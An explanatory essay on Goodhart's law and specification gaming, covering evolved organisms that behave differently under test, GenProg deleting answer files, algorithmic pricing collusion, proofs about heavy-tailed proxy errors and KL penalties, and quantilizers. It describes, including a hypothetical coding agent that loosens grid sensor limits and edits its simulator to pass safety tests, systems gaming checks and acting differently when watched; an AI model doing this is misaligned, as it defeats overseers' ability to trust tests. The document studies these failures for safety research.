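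Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from replicating faster over time. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. The population's replication rate held steady at first, then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's inputs and to replicate quickly everywhere else. Making the test inputs more like ordinary ones reduced the problem but didn't end it. Ofria solved it by tracking replication rates down each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

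No organism had to know about the test for this to happen. Ofria's filter removed mutants that replicated quickly during testing, which left those that were slow everywhere and those that were slow only in the test. The second group left the most descendants, so they could take over no matter how rarely they first appeared. Any filter applied repeatedly to a varied population selects for passing the filter, which may not be what its designer wanted to select for.

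The organisms did not meet Hubinger and colleagues' conditions for deception, because they had no represented objective, no model of the selection and no expectation that the testing would end. They still behaved differently in the test than outside it, so it would have been wrong to use those conditions to rule this out in such simple programs.

Simple robots have evolved misleading signals too. In experiments by Sara Mitri and colleagues, robots that could switch on a blue light searched for food and avoided poison. When some robots had adapted to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to light up beside the poison. In other runs, where the robots also competed with each other, some lit up after finding food but drove behind it, where the others couldn't see the light. The robots did these things because they had inherited settings that had worked for their ancestors, not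 because they were thinking about what rivals believe, as a person would.

Another case shows how much harm a single lucky find can do. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution, scored each candidate by how closely its output matched correct answers stored in files. Nearly all the candidates were harmless, but one deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score.

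Evolution can be a very strong optimiser when strength is measured by the amount of search. It has no foresight, but it may try an enormous number of candidates. This is why it can look too weak to cheat when one examines a single organism, but strong enough when one examines the whole run.

The collection is strong evidence that blind selection can produce such failures, but only weak evidence of how often it does. Its organisers asked researchers for surprising stories, which excluded uneventful experiments, and published 32 of the 90 they received. Lehman and colleagues do say that the most common kind of surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

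### Pricing programs that kept prices high

Economists have studied a similar question with much more precise measurements. Collusion between companies seems to need an understanding between them, since each has to trust the other not to undercut it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would end up with collusive prices without being able to communicate or being told to collude.

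Two simulated firms sold competing products, and a program set the price for each. The programs used Q-learning, a method that stores a table of estimates and improves it by trial and error. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. There were 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so the table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries, each an estimate of the long-run profit from charging a certain price after a certain pair. After every period, the program changed one entry:

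new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next period)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ sets how much future profit counts. Calvano and colleagues studied the case with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95 most closely. If an entry stood at 5.0, the firm earned 0.3, and the best entry for the next period was 5.2, the new estimate would be 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 5.2) = 5.04. The programs charged random prices at first and gradually switched to whichever price had the highest estimate. They had no model of customers or of each other.

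Calvano and colleagues measured the result as:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what the firms earn when neither could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price, and monopoly profit is the most they could earn together. The profit gain is therefore 0% under normal competition and 100% under perfect collusion. It averaged between 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings, and 85% in the main case. It was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

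High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program may have failed to learn that a lower price would pay. Economists usually also require a scheme that punishes anyone who undercuts. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When future profit counted for little (δ = 0.35), the profit gain fell to 16%, of which up to about 12 percentage points could come from the coarse price grid. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned genuine collusion, including how to punish undercutting.

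Later work has questioned that conclusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports Abada and Lambin's view that seemingly collusive prices come from too little exploration, not from sophistication. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites another result that Q-learning programs don't collude if they keep trying enough random prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied to other critics that programs which explore at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies.

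The most direct challenge is *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), which repeated the main experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and found no punishment in any of five independent tests. Its explanation for the high prices is that once the programs stop exploring, neither tries a lower price, so neither corrects the estimates that make a lower price look bad. It also cites earlier evidence that the programs respond the same way whether a rival raises or cuts its price, whereas punishment should follow only a cut. The paper covers only one demand model and one price grid, but both match the original experiment's, so it seriously weakens the claim that punishment was keeping prices up.

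The inference from weakness depends less on which explanation is right, because customers paid high prices either way. If the programs did learn to punish, a table of numbers was enough for something that seemed to need an agreement. If they didn't, prices were high because the programs were too weak to discover that cutting them was profitable. In that case, a stronger learner would at first remove the failure, though a much stronger system that understood the market might bring it back by colluding on purpose.

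Memory gives an even clearer example of a faulty first premise, because customers can face high prices even when the pricing programs have no memory. A program that remembers nothing can't punish a rival for its last price, so it can't collude in the economists' sense. Such programs charged nearly competitive prices in Calvano and colleagues' own tests, but *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) explains how random drift in the programs' estimates can hold prices up for some time. The high prices can't last if each program updates its estimates for all prices at once instead of only the price it charged.

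The results are much weaker evidence about real markets. At the mid-point of the settings Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, which would be about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel find that Q-learning can reach collusive outcomes only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's aims, and only when competitors are committed to the same algorithm. There is also little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*.

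A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but programs learn strategies that are largely specific to their partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites other experiments in which competitive prices replaced collusion when the programs faced new opponents, or when their exploration favoured low prices.

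### What has to be planned

Blind selection found exploits, misleading signals and high prices, but what it can find depends largely on whether partial progress raises the score. Suppose an exploit requires 20 yes-or-no choices to be right, which happens by chance about once in a million tries. If each correct choice raises the score a little, a process that changes one choice at a time and keeps the improvements will find the exploit in at most 20 steps. If the score stays the same until all 20 are right, the process has nothing to guide it and needs about a million tries. With 100 choices, it needs at most 100 steps in the first case and about 10³⁰ tries in the second, which is too many to be practical.

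Ofria's organisms had this kind of guidance, because every mutant that got through the test left descendants at once. A plan to behave well for years and then seize a single opportunity offers no such guidance, because its steps bring no reward until the end and there are no earlier opportunities to learn from. We can therefore assume that a system that can't plan won't carry out such a scheme, unless some stronger process built it in.

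We can also reasonably assume that a weak system won't adapt quickly to a situation it hasn't encountered, in training or since. The pricing programs lost most of their gains when they changed partners, and the organisms' behaviour depended partly on particular inputs. A system that understood what it was doing could have adjusted straight away. New tests are therefore especially useful against weak systems, provided that nobody uses the results to select the next version. If someone does, later versions can come to pass the test for the wrong reasons.

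Even a sound conclusion that an optimiser is too weak to fail in a certain way applies only to the system as it was examined. More memory, new tools or a longer running time could give it the missing ability, and running more copies gives it more tries. Some designers keep a system weak on purpose, and the conclusion then holds only while that limit is in place.

The spam filter can mislead its owner without any grasp of what the owner believes. Suppose it can move a suspicious message to a folder or delete it, and every night its maker keeps the settings that drew the fewest complaints. Owners complain about good messages they find in the folder, but they can't complain about messages they never see. Over time, the filter will delete more, and its owner will come to believe it makes fewer mistakes than it does. However, the filter can't make up a story if the owner asks where a missing message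 went.

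## Mathematical results on selecting hard for an imperfect measure

The grader in the essay example scores one essay in a thousand far too high and makes no other kind of mistake. Most real measures are slightly wrong about everything. If a grader gives each essay a few points too many or too few, anyone who selects for high scores is partly selecting essays that were given too many points. Several mathematical papers work out how this affects progress towards the true goal as selection gets stronger. The answer depends mainly on how common very large mistakes are, and on whether they occur more often for bad options than for good ones.

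### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) imagine a regulator who can't observe the goal and so permits only states whose proxy score is above some threshold. A higher threshold means stronger selection. They describe four mechanisms that can make the proxy diverge from the goal.

The regressional mechanism comes from noise in the score. An option with a very high score probably has a high true value, but it probably also has a large error in its favour, so it tends to be worse than it looks. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect is unavoidable with an inexact measure. It occurs at every optimisation strength, because even with only two options, part of the better-scoring option's lead is due to luck.

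The extremal mechanism takes effect when selection reaches options unlike those from which people learned how the proxy relates to the goal. If the proxy is a simplification, such as a straight line fitted to a gentle curve, the error grows gradually. In other cases the relationship changes at a threshold. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate up to its design limit and read too low beyond it. Someone who selects only below the threshold sees no sign of the change.

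The causal mechanism arises when someone acts to raise the score instead of choosing among existing options. A wind map may show the best places for windmills, but building many in one place changes the wind there. A teacher who alters pupils' grades completely breaks the link between grades and learning. Even a weak optimiser can alter a grade, so this mechanism has no general strength threshold, although extreme interventions can achieve less than moderate ones.

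The adversarial mechanism requires another agent with different goals. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The threshold for this failure depends on the other agent's ability to find an opportunity, and the regulator may not need to select hard. Suppose a buyer's quality score rises with attractive packaging, and a supplier puts the best packaging on its most profitable products. Even mild selection by score then favours the products that earn the supplier the most.

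*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful, and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because Goodhart described a relationship that collapses, whereas noise alone may leave the selected options worse than their scores suggest but still better than average.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, add that the regressional mechanism tends to appear first as optimisation gets stronger, followed by the causal, extremal and adversarial ones. They warn that a proxy may not break down under weak optimisation, then fail suddenly once optimisation is strong enough to reach very different options. Adversaries are even harder to notice early, because they have a reason to wait until testing is over and because a search must be powerful before it produces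 adversaries of its own. Gao and colleagues advised caution in extending their measured trends to stronger models, because the models they tested were too weak to manipulate the proxy.

The order is only a rough tendency. Feldt's aircraft controllers, which scored perfectly by applying a force too large for the computer to store, reached an extreme case almost as soon as the search began. But the warning about weak optimisers holds whatever the order, as long as some boundary exists and weak selection doesn't reach it.

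### When harder selection keeps helping

Let M = G + ξ, where M is the proxy score, G is the goal and ξ is the error. A positive error means that the score is too high. Suppose that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same variance.

If an option scores m, its goal and its error must add up to m. The two have identical distributions, so neither is likely to be the larger, and each has an expected value of half the total:

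E[G | M = m] = m/2

With unequal variances, the goal's share of the score is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)), which is close to 1 for an accurate proxy.

The score overstates the goal by a factor of two here, but harder selection still raises the expected goal, by smaller and smaller amounts. If the goal has a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of ten options has an expected score of 2.2 and an expected goal of 1.1. These rise to 4.6 and 2.3 for the best of a thousand, and to 6.9 and 3.4 for the best of a million.

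Correcting the score for its likely error removes the disappointment. Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which the goal is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the score is the goal plus or minus 10, with even odds. A score of 11.3 must mean a goal of 1.3, because a goal of 21.3 is practically impossible. Picking the highest raw score from a thousand options gives the best of the roughly 500 that happened to gain 10 points, while correcting the scores first makes it possible to pick the best of all thousand. The correction requires a trustworthy estimate of how the errors are distributed, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that such estimates are often impossible to compute or rest on assumptions that may be false.

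### When large errors are common

Normally distributed errors quickly become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws are the standard example. Under one power law, the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1, so the chance of an error above 10 is one in a thousand.

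Suppose that half of a program's essays are good, with a value of 1, and half are bad, with a value of 0. The grader adds an independent error to each value, and a chooser picks at random among the essays that score above a threshold t. A good essay passes if its error is above t − 1, and a bad one passes if its error is above t. The odds that a selected essay is good are therefore:

P(ξ > t − 1) / P(ξ > t)

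With the power law, these odds are (t/(t − 1))³ for thresholds of 2 or more. They are 8 to 1 at a threshold of 2, about 1.4 to 1 at 10, and only 1.03 to 1 at 100. An essay can score 100 only with an enormous error, and the error required is only 1% smaller for a good essay than for a bad one. Quality therefore hardly affects which essays pass at that threshold, and the selected essays have almost the same mix of good and bad as the unselected ones.

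If the chance of an error above x is e^(−x), the odds are about 2.7 to 1 at every threshold above 1. With normal errors, the odds grow without limit, because each extra unit of error is so much rarer than the last that the good essays' head start matters more and more. The table shows the percentage of selected essays that are good for these three errors, with a standard deviation of 1 for the normal error:

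| Share of essays the chooser keeps | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2 | 69% | 73% | 88% |
| One in 10 | 87% | 73% | 78% |
| One in 100 | 95% | 73% | 65% |
| One in 1,000 | 97% | 73% | 57% |
| One in a million | 99.5% | 73% | 51% |

Suppose a teacher tests three graders by keeping the half of the essays that each scores highest. The teacher would prefer the grader with power-law errors, but if only the top one in a million essays were kept, that grader's selections would be barely better than random.

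Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error is independent of the goal and heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense, and the goal has a sufficiently thinner tail, the expected goal value of the selected options returns to the unselected average as the threshold rises. Their proof compares the ways a goal value and an error can add up to a very high score. A very bad goal value with an even larger error is too rare to affect the average much. Moderately large values of both are less likely than one extreme value, and an extremely good goal value is much rarer than an extreme error. Nearly all top scorers therefore combine an ordinary goal value with a huge error. With errors that large, slightly better and slightly worse options pass the threshold almost equally often, so selection hardly changes the average goal value.

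They also prove that the expected value of the goal grows without limit as selection gets harder, provided that the goal has no upper limit, the error is independent of the goal, and the chance that the error exceeds t + 1 becomes a vanishing fraction of the chance that it exceeds t as t grows. Normally distributed errors meet this last condition.

A heavy-tailed error does no such damage if the goal has an even heavier tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows this for power laws. Among the top scorers, the correlation between score and goal approaches 1 when the goal has the heavier tail and becomes negative when the error does.

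If goal and error follow the same power law, the argument from the normal case still applies and the expected goal is half the score. But a very high score nearly always comes from an extreme value of either the goal or the error, rather than both, so the selected option's goal value is very high about half the time and ordinary otherwise.

The strength at which harm begins also varies. For a goal between 0 and 1 and a power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between score and goal before selection. With a correlation of 0.99, a regulator could keep the top 14% but no smaller share. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. In one of their cases where the goal also followed a power law, the rule would have set the limit at one option in 256, but harm appeared only at about one in four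 million, so the rule is a poor guide when the goal has no upper limit.

### What the regimes are called

The papers use "weak" and "strong" for different results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers goes to zero, and strong if it becomes negative.

That correlation can be misleading. In the normal case, it falls to zero even though the expected goal keeps rising, because the top scorers all have nearly the same score. In the power-law essay example with a threshold of 10, the correlation is negative. Under that power law, errors above x average 1.5x. Bad essays are selected when their error exceeds 10, so their average score is 15. Good essays get one extra point for quality, so they are selected when their error exceeds 9. Those errors average 13.5, which makes their average score 14.5. Yet selection still raises the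 share of good essays from 50% to 58%.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore base their definitions on the expected goal as selection hardens:

- **No Goodhart:** the expected goal rises to its maximum, and the score stays positively correlated with the goal among the top scorers.
- **Benign:** the expected goal rises to its maximum, although that correlation goes to zero.
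- **Weak:** the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** the expected goal falls to its minimum.

Applying both sets of definitions to the same cases gives different labels. In the first three rows, the error is independent of the goal.

| Goal and error | Expected goal as selection hardens | 2024 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
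| Goal between 0 and 1, exponential error | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Goal between 0 and 1, power-law error | Rises, then falls back to its average | Strong | Weak |
| Error with its thickest tail where the goal is worst | Falls without limit | Infinite | Strong |

Kwa and colleagues call the return to the average "catastrophic Goodhart", but the result is milder than the name suggests. All the gains from selection disappear, yet the selected options are no worse on average than random ones from the baseline, so the outcome is catastrophic only if the baseline already is.

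The sign of the error can cause confusion too. Majka and El-Mhamdi first write G = M + ξ, then use M = G + ξ for their results, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang do. A large positive error means that an option is much better than its score under the first formula, but much worse under the second. Someone who combined the theorems with the first formula would therefore mistake the dangerous tail for a harmless one.

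### Errors that depend on the goal

Independence is a convenient assumption, but it often fails. For example, if a fluent style fools a grader, the grader's largest errors will be on fluent essays with little content.

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption for goals and errors that are jointly normal. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected goal above a high threshold m is approximately:

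E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 4 and b = 1, the expected goal value is 0.8 times the threshold if c = 0, 0.71 times the threshold if c = 1, and equal to the threshold if c = −1. Negative covariance helps because good options then tend to score too low, so one that still scores highly is probably very good. In this family, a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never becomes harmful, because the goal's share of the score is the same at every level.

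Other kinds of dependence between the goal and the error can make hard selection fail even without heavy tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for options whose goal is between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The chance of a goal of 10 or more is about one in 10²³, whereas an ordinary option, with a goal between −1 and 1, needs only an error of about five standard deviations to score 10. Nearly all the top scorers are therefore ordinary options. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected goal as 0. The correct limit is 1, because ordinary options near the top of the range need slightly less error, but their conclusion that harder selection stops finding the better options that exist still holds.

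El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that hard selection can lead to an outcome much worse than average. In their example, the error has the same mean and variance for every value of the goal, but its tail is thicker where the goal is worse. Hard selection favours options whose error has the thickest tail, so the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Checking only the average size of the error would not reveal this problem.

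Errors with a thinner tail aren't always safer. In another of Majka and El-Mhamdi's cases, the goal averages 1 and can't fall below 0, and low values of the goal tend to come with large errors. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², the expected goal at a threshold of 10 is about 0.01. If the chance is 1/x³, it is about 0.001. Large errors are rarer in the second case, but they are a more reliable sign of a bad option.

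Feedback between a program and its users may produce such errors in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards what they have already seen. The proxy estimated the user's satisfaction but underestimated this shift. Across 100,000 random versions of the program, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest proxy score achieved less than 2% of the highest goal value reached by any version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider this toy model compelling evidence about real systems.

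### Penalties for moving away from the baseline

Developers often train a language model to earn a high score from a reward model, a program that predicts human judgements. To limit the damage from the reward model's mistakes, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

expected reward − β × KL divergence

The penalty subtracts β from the reward for each unit of distance from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed, because a model can then reach any average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original.

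Suppose the original model's chance of a reward above x is 1/x³. A new model raises the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred. This adds about 15 points to the average reward and moves the model 0.22 bits from the original. Another model raises the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000, and its answers are otherwise like the original's. Its average reward also rises by about 15 points, but it is only 0.0004 bits from the original. If the goal itself is light-tailed, such a small change can't noticeably improve how well the model achieves it.

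With exponential tails, either change would require about 14 bits. The penalty works in this case because extreme rewards are too rare for a model to produce without incurring a large penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the goal are independent and both light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make the expected value of the goal arbitrarily high.

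The failure theorem proves that bad models exist, but not that training would find one. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, reward and distance are more likely to grow together, which could improve results on the goal. They think failure is more likely when developers hold the distance at a fixed value. At that distance, a model can still raise its reward by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting the quality of its other answers fall.

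Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, the rewards for 16,000 texts from a language model looked roughly normally distributed, but the rewards for 30,000 random strings were harder to interpret. They then ran an automated search for strings that Starling scored highly. If a language model produced the best of these strings 1% of the time, it would move more than 13 nats from its original behaviour and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. They concluded that the tails looked light.

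That is reassuring about this way of defeating a penalty, but it doesn't show that the errors are harmless. A reward combines the goal with the error, so the reward's tail is only indirect evidence about the error's tail. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality fell under hard optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because the errors depended on quality. If they are right, measuring tails would not have predicted the fall.

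### What weak selection leaves unknown

The theorems' conclusions depend on the tail of the error, but nobody knows the tails of most real errors. Good results under weak selection don't reveal them. Suppose a teacher reads 1,000 random essays from the program and finds no fluent nonsense. At 95% confidence, as many as 0.3% of the program's essays could still be nonsense. If 0.3% are, and the grader scores them highest, someone who draws 1,000 new essays and keeps the highest-scoring one will get nonsense 95% of the time.

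The teacher learns more by reading the top scorers. The program could write a million essays, and the teacher could read the ten that the grader likes best. Those ten would show what a chooser of that strength returns, but not what a stronger one would return from a billion essays. Extending the trend is also risky. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang ran calculations for a log-normal error, another heavy-tailed kind, the expected goal rose, fell and then rose again. They could not prove this pattern and warn that the calculations may be unreliable.

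*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can measure the tail of the error in a proxy for human preferences, because nobody can write those preferences down as a formula. The error can grow in any of the many respects that the proxy leaves out, so the paper considers it unlikely to have a thinner tail than the goal. It therefore calls strong Goodhart, in the 2024 sense, a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Because developers can't find the breaking point in advance, it concludes that they need a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity.

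The theorems support caution, but not the claim about the default. As the paper acknowledges, they cover particular families of distributions. Having many sources of error doesn't by itself create a heavy tail, since small independent errors add up to something close to a normal distribution. A heavy tail requires that a single error can be enormous. Even then, errors that are independent of the goal only return it to its average. The paper's warning about losing control of AI also needs its separate argument that capable systems tend to seek resources and resist correction whatever their goals are.

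Developers who can't predict the breaking point might still notice it as they approach. They could raise the optimiser's strength in small steps, check how well the true goal is met after each one, and stop when the results get worse. This is reasonable where people can judge the results and undo the damage. It fails if the first serious error is irreversible or if the system behaves differently during checks, and those cases are the paper's main concerns.

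The limit is also hard to choose without knowing the breaking point. A limit close to strengths that people have already tested is safer than none, but if the tails are light, it prevents improvements that harder selection would have brought.

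## Mathematical results on limiting an optimiser's strength

Developers who can't tell how far a proxy can be optimised before it fails could limit the system's strength on purpose. For example, they could keep its behaviour close to what they already trust, or let it stop at the first result that is good enough. Some of these limits have mathematical guarantees under certain conditions, but a limit that works today may not stay in place.

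### How a capable agent could do worse than an ignorant one

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy model a designer, an agent and an environment. The environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. The true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. It is "consequentialist" because it depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. The designer gives the agent a proxy reward that carries some information about the true reward. The agent knows the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

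The paper compares this agent with two kinds of ignorant agent. The first knows nothing about either the environment or the true reward. The contemporary value is the best average true reward that any policy can achieve under those conditions. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.

The primordial value is the best average true reward an agent can achieve when it knows the environment perfectly but maximises a proxy unrelated to what the designer wants. For example, a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. The paper considers cases where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher. It calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two, which must be at least half a standard deviation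 above the primordial value.

The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid keeps running under human management, and random edits would rarely pass review. A very capable agent that aims to minimise outages could loosen the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests. This would reduce the number of outages but increase the risk of a huge blackout.

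### How much a safe objective has to specify

The main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if the agent is to stay at or above the threshold on average:

bits needed ≥ (1/A) × [T × log₂(T/P) + (1 − T) × log₂((1 − T)/(1 − P))]

T is the threshold, and P is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. The highest probability with which any policy could produce a given outcome depends on the environment. A is the average of this probability over the environments that the designer considers possible, for the outcome where that average is largest. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability T and one that lands heads with probability P.

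A simplified case from the paper shows where the two factors come from. Suppose that every outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), and that one in 1,024 is safe. The outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, and the environment will allow only one group, but the designer doesn't know which. Picking out a safe outcome takes 10 bits. The proxy has to do this for every group, because any of them might be the one that matters, so the designer needs 10,000 bits. If it is enough for the agent to be safe half the time, the requirement falls to about 4,000 bits. (In this simple case, P is just the primordial value.)

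For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of everything it will observe. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one record might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions in case some turn out to be unattainable. They conclude that no designer could supply enough information.

The theorem is sound, but that estimate is right only if safe records are an astronomically small share of the possible ones. The number of bits needed to pick out a safe record depends on how rare safe records are, not on their length. If one in 1,024 is safe, 10 bits are enough even for a record of many terabytes. Safe records might be rare enough for the estimate to hold if nearly all possible records are meaningless noise.

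The theorem also assumes that the agent can't infer anything about one outcome's value from the value of another. Learning that one blackout is bad would not help it judge a blackout a minute later. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into clusters, where all outcomes in a cluster have the same reward. A is then the chance of reaching a cluster rather than an exact record. If a capable agent could nearly always reach the cluster "the grid runs as it did last year", A would be close to 1, and the designer would no longer need millions of alternatives.

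Marklund and colleagues argue that clusters would help little, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. They illustrate this with an extreme case in which the agent can produce either every record in a cluster or none. This is the least convincing step in their argument, because an agent may be unable to produce one exact series of sensor readings and still find it easy to keep the lights on.

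Both theorems also assume that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to how good it is, and that the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. They don't cover a designer who can correct the agent as it works, and the paper recommends research on this as a way to reduce risk without giving up capability. It also acknowledges that trained systems don't explicitly maximise such an objective when people use them. The result therefore identifies a way for competence to cause catastrophe, but doesn't show that real designers need an impossible amount of information.

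### A limit that is both safe and useful

The same paper proves that a limited agent can benefit from a poor proxy. It starts from the policies that tie for best when nobody knows anything about the environment or the true reward, and gives them equal probability. The agent then chooses new probabilities to maximise:

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the starting probabilities

The number λ is the optimisation pressure. The solution is a Boltzmann optimiser with power λ that chooses among policies by their expected proxy reward.

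Marklund and colleagues call their result Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive level of pressure that together give an average true reward above the contemporary value. The law requires that the policies tied as best for an ignorant agent sometimes differ in true value. It doesn't apply if doing nothing is that agent's only best policy, because then there are no tied policies to select from.

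The proof builds a proxy by adding random noise to a small fraction η of the true reward. As the pressure rises from zero, the average true reward at first rises at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the tied policies. For example, suppose two tied policies have true values of 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 0.5 at zero pressure, and the variance is 0.01. If η is 0.1, the initial rate is 0.001, so a pressure of 0.1 raises the average to about 0.5001.

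That tiny gain is enough to prove the theorem. The result covers a proxy constructed for the proof, at a pressure that may be close to zero, although the paper's summary claims "valuable outcomes" from the right limit. A developer who already has a proxy can't use the result to work out how much pressure is safe, or whether a safe amount would be enough to do anything useful. The guarantee also applies to the average outcome, so particular outcomes can still be bad.

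### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which limits an optimiser's strength with a number, q. It ranks possible actions by score and chooses at random from the top fraction q of a baseline distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests a baseline in which each action is as likely as it would be for a human. Demski and Garrabrant compare the idea to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be fine even if you can't vouch for any particular apple.

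The guarantee follows from how the quantilizer assigns probabilities. Let p(a) be the baseline probability of action a, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantilizer gives each action in the top fraction a probability of p(a)/q and every other action a probability of zero. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as before, so:

expected harm ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × the baseline's expected harm

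A quantilizer with q = 1% samples from the top hundredth of the baseline distribution, so its expected harm is at most 100 times the baseline's. Its KL divergence from the baseline is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, and every action it takes scores at least that many bits on Yudkowsky's measure.

If the essay chooser were a 1% quantilizer, it would pick at random from the top-scoring 1% of essays. The top-scoring 0.1% are nonsense, so it would return nonsense 10% of the time. This is 100 times the baseline rate of 0.1%, which is the most the bound allows, so the bound can't be any tighter.

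Best-of-n has a similar bound, since it makes no essay more than n times as likely. The best of 100 therefore has the same guarantee as the 1% quantilizer, but on average about 1% of the program's essays would rank above its choice, compared with 0.5% for the quantilizer. Taylor proved that no method gets a higher expected score than a quantilizer under the same limit on how much likelier any action can become.

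The bound depends on the random choice. *When to use quantilization* points out that a chooser which always settles on one action has no such bound, because that action might contain all of the hidden harm. Adding a penalty for unusual actions to the chooser's score doesn't fix this, since it may still settle on a single action.

### What the quantilizer's bound leaves out

The bound depends on how safe the baseline is. If a person has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster, a 1% quantilizer based on that person could have a one-in-1,000 chance. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted baseline would come from. A model that imitates people might be accurate about common actions but wrong about rare ones, and the quantilizer could make those errors 100 times as frequent.

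Repeated choices can make the bound almost useless. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and a person would take each step with 1% probability. The baseline probability of the whole plan is then one in 10²⁰. If every step is in the top hundredth at the time, a 1% quantilizer that chooses one step at a time will carry out the plan with certainty. Its developers could instead apply it once to complete ten-step plans, which would keep the factor at 100. The 6.6 bits of selection would then be spread over all ten steps, an average of less than one bit per step. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also do poorly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

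A quantilizer can't reliably find rare good options either. If one researcher in a million would propose a certain treatment, a 1% quantilizer will propose it at most once in 10,000 attempts on average. To propose it every time, the quantilizer would need a q of one millionth or less, and the bound on harm would then be at least a million times the baseline's harm. A quantilizer also never chooses a useful option that scores just below the cut-off.

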